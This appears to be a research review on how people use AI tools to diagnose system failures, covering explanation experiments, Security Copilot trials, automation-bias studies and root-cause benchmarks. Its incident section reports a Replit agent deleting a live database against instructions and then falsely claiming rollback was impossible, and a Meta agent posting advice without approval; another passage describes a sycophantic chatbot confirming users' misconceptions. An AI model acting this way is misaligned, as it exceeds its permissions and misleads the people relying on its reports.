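Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, found that adding more context does not always make an explanation more helpful. They built a program that takes a picture of the scene and works out how the objects in it relate to one another, for example that a credit card is underneath a newspaper. One version of the explanation listed everything the program had found about the object the robot was trying to pick up. Another included only the facts ranked most likely to have caused the failure.

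The study had 90 non-experts in six groups of 15. Each person diagnosed 16 failures without an explanation and 16 more in their group's condition. Overall, people who read the ranked explanations improved more at naming the cause than people who read the full list, a vaguer explanation (that the card was "occluded", for instance) or no explanation. This was true even when the full list contained no errors. The list included the cause, but people had to find it among facts that didn't matter.

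The program's own ranked explanations had helped people name the cause, but when a single object was in the way, they did not significantly improve people's solutions. In that case, only ranked explanations based on a correct description of the scene did. The researchers gave the program the objects' names and positions, and it identified the relations between objects correctly 85% of the time. A robot that also had to recognize the objects would probably make more mistakes.

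AI tools for cloud incidents have the same problem on a larger scale, since they can find dozens of unusual readings during an outage. Picking out the reading that matters is harder for a non-expert operator than for the people in this experiment, who could look at a picture of the kitchen.

### Confident but no more accurate

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted the kitchen experiment to a robot that inspects industrial sites for a remote operator. They analysed 238 sets of responses from members of the public recruited online. Each person watched videos of a simulated robot at a gas station, including five failed missions. After each video, they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and did both again. There were four kinds of explanation, as in the kitchen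 experiment, and a control text that only restated the robot's goal.

Explanations that included context made people's answers more accurate, with or without history. Explanations without context did not, and average accuracy fell slightly, though not significantly. Yet people who read the failed action with its history became significantly more confident. When the battery was low, for example, this explanation described the robot setting off, slowing to a stop and being unable to continue. This was true, but it only described symptoms people had just seen in the video. Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences in real operations.

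People trusted the robot most when the explanation included both context and history. Adding history to context did not clearly help them name the cause, so history may have done more for trust than for understanding. The risk for an AI tool that explains incidents is that it gives a detailed timeline of an outage without explaining the cause. The participants were not running a real system, and Robb and colleagues think that experts might find the long explanations too wordy.

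### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

In the robot experiments, the explanation was the only help people received. Commercial AI tools also search and summarize logs and answer questions. Microsoft's researchers have run several randomized trials of one such tool, Security Copilot, a language-model assistant for security and IT staff. Each trial compared people who had the tool with people who did the same tasks without it. Microsoft sells Security Copilot, so it had an interest in the results.

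In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested 149 people with basic IT skills but no security expertise, and later 147 security professionals. Both groups investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), Bono and Xu tested 181 freelancers on everyday IT problems. Just over half had less than a year's experience of managing devices. In the sign-in tasks, they had to find which access policies had stopped people from signing in. In the device tasks, they had to identify which settings broke the company's rules and which policies might be causing a user's problem.

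| Trial | People | Average score without Copilot | Average score with Copilot | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 149 | 7.15 of 15 | 9.67 of 15 | 26% |
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 147 | 9.07 of 15 | 9.74 of 15 | 23% |
| Bono and Xu, sign-in problems | 181 | 1.23 of 3 | 1.80 of 3 | 45% |
| Bono and Xu, device problems | 181 | 1.97 of 3 | 2.47 of 3 | 16% |

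The time savings are estimates. People without Copilot were less accurate, and many of the novices gave up and guessed, which is quick. The researchers therefore calculated how long people without the tool would have needed to become as accurate as those who had it.

Novices' accuracy rose by 35% with Copilot, compared with 7% for professionals. The gap between their gains was largest on multiple-choice questions about how to respond to the attack, which come closest to testing the choice of action. On these questions, novices scored 3.87 out of 5 with Copilot and 2.70 without it, while professionals scored almost the same either way. Copilot also slowed professionals down, probably because it often took more than 20 seconds to open. Among the IT administrators, the less experienced also seemed to gain more accuracy, but the difference was not significant.

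These are substantial gains, but the tasks were easier than a real incident in some ways. Edelman and colleagues note that they matched the questions closely to what Copilot can do, whereas in a real incident someone has to decide what to ask. Participants in the IT trial could view the system but not change it, so they didn't have to fix anything. Even with Copilot, the administrators earned only 60% of the points on sign-in problems.

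The trials also show how easily researchers can mistake good text for understanding. Edelman and colleagues asked people to write a summary of the attack and counted how many of 15 key facts it contained. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 on average, while those without it included 5.9. But Copilot could write such a summary itself and people were free to copy it, so a novice could have scored well without understanding the attack. The language model that graded the summaries also did not check them for unsupported claims.

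Microsoft's later trials also found large gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 identity administrators tasks such as merging access policies and finding gaps in them. Those with an AI agent were 48% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, took 43% less time. These tasks were planned work and didn't involve diagnosing a failure. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that judges whether reported emails are malicious. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate. The agent sorted the emails by priority and explained its verdicts, and Bono found that each contributed to the analysts' efficiency. The other trials compare the whole tool with no tool, so they don't show how much of the gain came from explanations.

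Bono and Xu also cite a 2023 field experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at work. An AI assistant increased the number of issues the agents resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. Support agents do more than diagnose faults, but resolved issues are a better measure of performance than multiple-choice answers.

### AI-written error messages for programmers

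Programming errors allow a stricter test, because researchers can check whether the repaired program works. The error messages that beginners get are often short and full of jargon. Several researchers have studied whether AI-written versions help beginners fix their code.

Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, had 106 first-year students repair six faulty C programs. For each program, a student saw the standard error message, an explanation by GPT-4 or one handwritten by Santos. GPT-4's six explanations had no major technical errors, and each included a fully corrected program. But students were significantly faster with GPT-4 than with the standard message on only one program, by about 29 seconds, and were 15 seconds slower on another. The handwritten explanations suggested equivalent fixes, but students using them were faster than those using the standard messages on four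 of the six programs, by 44 to 122 seconds, and faster than those using GPT-4 on the same four.

The presentation may account for much of this. Each handwritten explanation began with the error, showed the relevant piece of code and then added a short hint or note. GPT-4's explanation came after the original error message, so some students may have stopped reading before they reached it. GPT-4 also presented its correction as a full copy of the program with one mistake repaired. Santos designed both the tasks and the handwritten explanations, which may have given those explanations an advantage. The tasks were easy enough that students fixed 98% of the programs, so the experiment could show differences in speed but hardly any in success.

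In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) ran a similar test with 103 programmers, 38 of whom scored lower on a skills assessment. Each person tried to fix one Python program using either the standard error message, a brief AI-written one that suggested what to do, or a longer AI-written one that explained the reasoning. People rated the brief AI-written messages as clearer and less demanding than the standard ones. But neither AI version significantly improved the share of people who fixed the program, the number of attempts or the time taken. The messages came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better. The experiment could also have missed a real benefit, because with about 35 people per message type, the share who fixed the program would have had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be significant.

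Larger trials in real courses did find benefits. Wang, Mitchell and Piech (2024), in *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, compared several types of error message among 8,762 students from 146 countries in a free online course. The researchers judged messages written by OpenAI's GPT to be the most helpful, and found no significant difference between students from different backgrounds. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, randomly gave half of 257 first-semester students GPT-4 feedback alongside the standard messages. The feedback explained the error and how to fix it, but didn't supply corrected code. On tasks with the feedback, these students had final scores about 3 percentage points higher than the other group, and about 6 points higher on hard tasks. They were also less likely to submit a program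 seven or more times without solving the task.

AI-written messages probably help beginners a little, but too little for small experiments to detect reliably. These gains are much smaller than Microsoft's, perhaps partly because a standard error message already shows a programmer roughly where to look, whereas people without Copilot had to search the logs themselves.

Beginning programmers also have an advantage over operators because they can rerun the program after each attempt and see at once whether the fix worked, without harming anyone. An operator's failed attempt can do harm, since restarting the wrong database makes the outage worse.

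### Feeling helped

People tend to overestimate how much AI tools help them. Security novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but those without it took only 5 minutes longer. That comparison slightly understates Copilot's benefit, because so many people without it gave up. The IT trial, which adjusted for differences in accuracy, found a saving of 18 minutes, but 64.5% of the administrators thought they had saved more than 20, and 41.9% more than 30. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reports a similar gap in a trial of another Microsoft assistant on ordinary office work, where people estimated that they had saved 36 minutes but had actually saved 12.

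The programming experiments show the same tendency. Students in the study by Santos and Becker rated GPT-4's explanations well above the standard messages, even though they rarely fixed the code faster with them. The ratings had some value, since students rated the handwritten explanations highest and those did help most. But the ratings alone would have suggested that GPT-4's explanations helped students fix the code, when mostly they made no measurable difference.

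Some studies of explanations measure only people's impressions of them. Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, showed 74 people a robot's failures, with explanations that combined speech, a picture and a written plan. In some explanations, the speech contradicted the rest. These contradictions affected whether people believed the explanation was correct and sufficient. The published results do not show how often people identified the real cause, so they provide little evidence of whether an operator would have known what to do.

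Feeling helped can still have some value. Administrators with Copilot found their tasks much less draining than those without it, which could matter to someone handling an outage at night. But they did not feel any more effective or in control.

Operators may also learn less from the explanations than they assume. Zhou and colleagues tested whether students learned from the GPT-4 feedback by providing it for only the first half of each course module. In the second half, students who had received the feedback did no better than those who never had. A small team that has used an AI tool to explain outages for a year may therefore be no better prepared to handle an outage without it.

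## What operators do when the diagnosis is wrong

Many operators who rely on a diagnostic aid follow it the first time it is wrong, and some do so just after looking at readings that contradict it. The most detailed evidence comes from psychologists in Berlin, who trained engineering students as operators for a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft. The aids in these experiments displayed a short diagnosis and were not language models.

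### An aid that was right 18 times in a row

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 students supervised the simulated life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke and set off an alarm. The student then had to find the cause and order the matching repair, which took a minute, and control the affected part by hand in the meantime. If the student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed on. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so they could never give a fault their full attention.

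Students in the simulation had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers therefore knew which readings each student had opened before ordering a repair. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or rule out most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the student also had to change a setting and watch what happened.

Fourteen students worked without an aid, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. All three aids named the cause of the fault. The simplest did only that, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student agreed. Every student had learned the system in a session of four and a half hours and passed a test on it. The researchers told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis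 before ordering a repair.

The aids helped when they were right. Before they had an aid, students ordered the correct repair on the first try for 81 to 86% of faults, depending on the group. With an aid, they did so for almost all faults, while students who never had one reached about 91%. Students with an aid also found faults faster and reported a lower workload.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid ordered the repair it implied. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the students who followed the aid would probably have found the fault on their own.

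The number of students misled by the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly with how much the aid did. It misled six of the students whose aid only named the cause, seven of those whose aid also listed actions to take, and five of those whose aid carried out the actions itself. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and other experiments have found one. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Wrong information made the pilots perform worse than they did with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. These mixed results leave it unsettled whether advice on what to do makes a wrong diagnosis more dangerous.

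### Not checking, not taking in and not believing

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to let automated advice replace a person's own examination of the evidence. Of the 18 students who made errors, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so they had not simply stopped checking.

Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who later caught its error took about as long as those who missed it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, as one would expect of people who had noticed something odd, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

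In a second experiment, the researchers asked people what they had seen. This time, 88 engineering students used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped. The student then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings he or she had opened, and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, and they had done so in three ways:

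- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was in fact much lower.
- One had seen the contradiction, could describe it and followed the aid anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

In a hypothetical checkout outage, an AI tool wrongly blames an overloaded database. Operators could miss the error in three ways. One restarts the database without opening the graph of its processor use. Another opens the graph as a routine step before a restart but doesn't register that it shows 12%. A third notices the 12% and finds it strange, but assumes the tool has taken it into account.

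The evidence for the second kind of error, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing, is suggestive but limited to four people's answers and the timing data from the first experiment. A click shows only that a reading was on the screen, and the students may have taken it in and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. Hard questions alone don't explain the errors, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. Either way, a record showing that an operator opened the right graph is weak evidence that the operator checked the diagnosis.

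Non-expert operators may also not understand the readings, a problem these experiments were not designed to show. The students had learned what each reading meant, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. A shop owner might look carefully at the 12% and remember it perfectly, but have no idea whether it is low for a database. The owner has then checked as thoroughly as the best students but still cannot reject the diagnosis.

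### Effort and experience

People check less when checking is more work. In the first experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings when they needed two, and 93% when they needed three or four. For the most complex faults, they completed 91% of the steps. On those faults, the students whose aid was the most automated completed fewer steps than the others. They usually opened the readings but skipped the hardest and most informative step, which was changing a setting to tell two possible causes apart.

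The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a much larger experiment with similar results, a randomized trial in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from handling an outage, but operators have more reason to avoid extra effort during an outage, because every minute spent checking prolongs it.

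Having seen the aid fail makes a large difference to whether people follow a wrong diagnosis. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. They also varied how many correct diagnoses came just before the final, wrong one. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 followed the final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | Aid never wrong before | Aid wrong once before |
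|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (p < 0.03). The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, so a long run of good advice did not make the students careless within a few hours.

The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, while students who had not seen a failure opened 92%. How much people say they trust a tool is therefore an uncertain guide to how carefully they check it.

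The lesson seems to be specific to the kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) trained 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the simulation and analysed the results of 23. During practice, half of the students met two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The others were only told that failures were possible. In the test, the aid correctly diagnosed nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. At the next missed alarm, the two groups were almost equal (22% and 18%), since everyone had met one by then.

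The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Practice with missed alarms had made no difference to this commission error. It had taught students to watch the system when the aid gave no alarm, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by their group, students who met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Training therefore has to include the kind of failure it is meant to prepare people for. Experiencing an outage that a monitoring tool failed to report does not teach an operator to question the tool's explanations.

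In the 2008 study, most of the errors came from poor checking. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened on average 49% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, while those who rejected it had opened 89%. Only a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything that could have proved it wrong, compared with 11 of 18 in the first 2012 experiment.

The rate of commission errors also varied widely, from 74% in this study to 43% and 20% in the two later ones, counting only first failures. The students in the last study had two practice sessions before the experiment, which may have helped, but none of the studies tested that. There is no single figure for how often people follow a wrong diagnosis, even among similar people using nearly the same simulation.

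### A wrong diagnosis compared with none

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared a wrong diagnosis with the sudden loss of the diagnostic aid. Participants ran a simulated environmental control system, first for several trials with an aid that was always right. In the next trial, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Accuracy fell much more in the group given wrong advice than in the group that lost the aid, which was only modestly less accurate than before but took longer to reach a diagnosis.

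Unlike people with no advice, people with wrong advice have no signal that they need to work out the cause themselves. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should indicate when it is less confident. An AI tool that explains incidents may therefore be safer showing no cause than showing a doubtful one without marking it as doubtful. An aid that is sometimes wrong may still be better than none, depending on how often it is wrong and how well people do without it.

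### Tired operators

Incidents often happen at night, when operators may be tired. In another experiment with the life-support simulation, participants were less likely to follow the aid's first wrong diagnosis when they were tired, although one would expect them to rely on it more. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Seven of the 16 who met the first wrong diagnosis in the daytime followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night.

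At night, the students spent longer checking (23 seconds per fault, against 20 in the day) and opened more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%). They seem to have known that they were tired and to have compensated. The extra care took more effort, by their own account, and slowed their responses in one of their side tasks.

With 16 people in each half, the size of the effect is uncertain. The students were taking part in a study, had slept normally the night before and had a fairly light workload, which probably made it easier to be careful. None of them had just been woken by an alarm, as an engineer might be. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that tired people simply stop checking.

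### When the aid is taken away

Using an aid could also weaken the skill that operators need when it fails, but about two hours of aided work did not do so in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. All the students worked without an aid at the beginning and end. Those who used an aid in between identified as many faults correctly at the end as at the beginning and did so faster, like the students who had practised by hand throughout.

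When controlling the system by hand, however, students whose aid had only named the cause or listed the actions kept the oxygen level within its limits better at the end than at the beginning. Students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. The difference between these groups was significant, though the researchers call the evidence weak. In the sleep-loss experiment, students who lost the aid that carried out the actions took noticeably longer to find faults at night than in the daytime, while students who lost the simpler aid did not.

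The pattern makes sense because people keep the skills they use. Students who had to check a diagnosis still practised diagnosis, while those whose aid did the repairs no longer practised control. An operator who reads an AI explanation and then applies the fix by hand would therefore keep some skill at fixing, unlike one who clicks "approve".

However, two hours is very short, and the researchers point out that their experiment may underestimate such effects, which normally develop over months or years. The participants had also just learned to diagnose the faults. A non-expert operator may have no such skill to lose and, like the programming students with GPT-4's feedback, may not develop it by using the tool.

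### Students, experts and non-specialists

All the life-support experiments tested trained students using an aid in a simulation, and each person saw only one or two wrong diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis is a surprise only the first time, so the rates describe the first failures of a tool that has been almost perfect. Current AI tools are much less reliable. People who use a tool that is wrong every week will probably learn to be more careful, or will stop reading it.

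The students also had nothing real at stake, which may make over-reliance look more common than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited crowdworkers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found only weak signs of bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

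The working habits of some professionals fit this. *ARGUS* (2026), which evaluates a diagnostic tool for cloud systems, involved six engineers from one company's on-call team, who verify each suggested command before running it. This is limited evidence because the sample was small, the engineers were assessing a tool their own organization had developed, and nobody planted a wrong diagnosis to see whether their checks would catch it.

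Expertise helps but does not fully protect operators. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that both novices and experts fail to monitor automation properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice did not prevent this. A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

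Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The two groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so nobody could have told from those cases which group was more vulnerable to wrong ones. An organization that judges its operators by how well they do when the AI tool is right could likewise fail to notice who is more vulnerable to its errors.

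*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. According to the review, showing people the AI's reasons does not reliably help them reject wrong advice, and sometimes makes them trust it more.

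The survey's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact rates from laboratory studies, but it gives little reason to expect non-expert operators to resist bad advice. The people who resisted it were experts doing familiar tasks, unlike a non-expert operator handling an incident.

### Wrong answers from language models

Since 2025, researchers have begun planting errors in the advice of real language models. The experiment closest to a failure diagnosis is a medical one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included training in critically evaluating AI output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers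 had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first. These figures cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had good advice, so the difference on the flawed cases was probably larger. The physicians were qualified, had taken a course on this danger and were free to ignore the AI.

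*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, planted errors in three of six recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians received the flawed set, and half also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be. Those who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Because no group received error-free advice, the trial does not show how much harm the errors did, but it does show that physicians without the cues could have done better.

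Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied people with much less knowledge. They had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers did not plant errors. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and the weakest students gained the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change. They noticed the AI's influence but apparently could not tell whether it had helped.

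Studies of programmers come closer to the work of fixing a system. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, sometimes gave suggestions that looked reasonable but sent programmers in a fruitless direction. Experts often sensed something was wrong and ignored these suggestions, while novices were at serious risk of failing the task. Complete novices could still benefit when the bug was simple. The sample was small, and the model produced the errors itself.

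How a novice uses the chatbot also seems to matter. In *Who's the Leader?* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning code with ChatGPT. Those who asked open questions and followed its suggestions generally did worse than those who had a plan and asked specific questions. The novices who followed ChatGPT more often accepted its wrong answers, while those with a plan more often rejected its right ones. The novices with a plan may have known more to begin with, so this does not prove that asking specific questions would help everyone.

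A chatbot can also reinforce an operator's mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 people debug machine-learning code with two chatbots, one much more inclined to agree with the user. Participants brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on each about as much. But they spent significantly more of their time over-relying on the agreeable one, because it confirmed their misconceptions. Simulated aids like the one in the spacecraft cannot do this, since they show the same diagnosis whatever the operator thinks. If an operator asks an AI tool "It's the database, isn't it?", the tool may say yes whether or not the database is at fault.

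No published experiment appears to have deliberately given a wrong language-model diagnosis to non-specialists handling a live incident. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers, but its participants were working on set tasks in a laboratory, not restoring a failing system. It is also unclear whether fluent writing makes things worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that confident prose persuades people more than the evidence behind it warrants, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

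### Replit: a rollback that was supposed to be impossible

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, people acted on, or nearly acted on, wrong AI advice in real systems. In each case, the person had a way to check the advice. These incidents can't be used to estimate an error rate, because incidents become news when something goes wrong.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application by instructing an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. It then told him that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit said it would keep development databases separate from live ones.

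The agent's false statement was about the remedy, not the cause. Lemkin knew what had happened to his data, but he might have given up on it or started rebuilding it by hand. The best way to check the agent's statement was to try a rollback. A rollback can overwrite newer data, but he had little left to overwrite. Replit's support staff or documentation could also have told him whether a rollback was possible. Of the three, he is the closest to a non-expert operator, because he depended on the agent both to run the system and to tell him what could be done when it failed.

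### Amazon: advice from an old wiki

The other two incidents involved employees of large technology companies, who had specialist colleagues to ask. In March 2026, after press reports about a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon published a statement about AI's role. It said that in one of the recent incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say what the advice was, how long the incident lasted or whether the engineer was trying to fix a failure at the time.

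The company says the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blames a user error, which its systems allowed to affect more than it should have. It also says that AI-written code played no part in any of the incidents, and that it has updated its internal guidance.

Press accounts of Amazon's internal documents give AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. The shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour incident in which customers could not check out. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon had not fully established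 safeguards for using generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The two accounts agree about the engineer and the wiki, but disagree about how much AI-assisted changes contributed to the other outages. Calling the incident a user error explains only part of it, because a commission error requires both wrong advice and a person who acts on it. The engineer could have checked when the wiki page was last edited, and compared it with the system's current settings or asked the team that owned the system. That is possible only if the tool shows which page it used, and Amazon has not said whether this one did.

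### Meta: two hours of exposed data

Also in March 2026, an employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. Another engineer gave the question to an AI agent, which posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For about two hours, the resulting change let engineers see company and user data they weren't authorized to access.

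Meta confirmed the incident and said that no user data had been mishandled. It also said that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from an AI, and that further checks would have prevented the exposure. On that account, labeling the advice as AI-written did not stop someone from acting on it. The obvious checks were to list who would gain access under the new settings before applying them, or to ask the team responsible for the data. Either would have worked even if the person checking knew nothing about how the agent reached its answer.

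## Scoring a diagnosis against the true cause

To measure how often an AI tool names the right cause, someone has to give it failures whose causes are already known and check its answers. Researchers call these failures a test set, or a benchmark if they publish them for others to use. The cause they accept as correct for each failure is the ground truth.

The marking rule alone can greatly change a model's score. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures. On average, the models found exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases but named at least one correct service in 76.0%.

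### Where known causes come from

Companies often publish reports after an outage, and these are an easy source of failures with a stated cause. *CloudIR-Bench*, published in October 2026, collects 950 of them: 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Microsoft Azure and 81 from Google Workspace. It excludes three other companies because most of their reports did not explain the cause and the fix in enough detail. Two people labelled each report separately and then settled their disagreements.

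The cause in such a report is whatever the company chose to publish. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, and found that they differ in structure and in how much they disclose. Readers can also interpret the same report differently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two CloudIR-Bench labellers was about 0.9 for Azure and the Google services, but only about 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, which supplied 60% of the benchmark's reports.

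An engineer's first verdict may also be wrong. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large cloud provider in which the on-call engineer saw active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The real cause was a container whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. If a test set had recorded the engineer's first verdict as the true cause, a correct diagnosis would have been scored as wrong.

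Fault injection, which means breaking a test system on purpose, avoids this problem because the researchers know what they broke. *RCAEval* (2024) offers 735 such failures, with 11 types of fault in three applications. But injected faults are often too simple. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public test sets and found that in most cases the broken service also showed the most prominent symptom. A tool could do well on these test sets by blaming whatever looks worst, which in the invented checkout example would be the database.

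Results from much simpler methods support this criticism. One statistical method uses no language model and ranks components by how far their readings are from normal. On the 90 recorded faults that Bi and colleagues used, it ranked the correct component first in 38.9% of cases, compared with 5.5% for a random ranking. Bi and colleagues also cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses that ignored the telemetry, scored highly on some public test sets. A tool's score therefore means little without the score of a crude method on the same cases.

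Researchers can also record the telemetry from a failure and replay it to many tools. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Every tool sees the same data, which makes comparisons fair. But OpenRCA also gives every tool the correct half-hour to examine, as Gopal and Krishnan point out, whereas an operator may not know when the trouble began.

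A recording also limits what the tool can investigate. The tool cannot measure the database's response times if nobody recorded them, and it cannot try a fix to see what happens. Some newer tests store a snapshot of the system that an agent can query with commands, while others keep the whole system running.

Recorded cases can also be faulty. Traversal, a company that sells AI for investigating incidents, argues in *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* that some cases do not contain enough evidence to identify the cause. Traversal has a commercial interest in the matter, but Bi and colleagues found similar problems in public test sets and rejected 194 of the 542 cases they screened. The most common fault, in 69 cases, was that something had already gone wrong during the period meant to show normal behaviour.

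### When the answer leaks into the question

A test is also useless if the tool can read the answer in its input. Companies write incident reports after the outage, when they know the cause, and often mention it in the summary. The CloudIR-Bench researchers removed such sentences before testing the models. They could not rule out that some models had seen the original reports in training, though they thought the low scores made memorization unlikely.

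Injected faults leave other clues. The program that breaks the system may appear in the telemetry, with its own log lines, so Bi and colleagues removed these traces. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 59 simulated incidents, instead penalizes models that name the injection program as the cause, although the program did literally cause the failure. Models that investigate for a long time sometimes give this answer.

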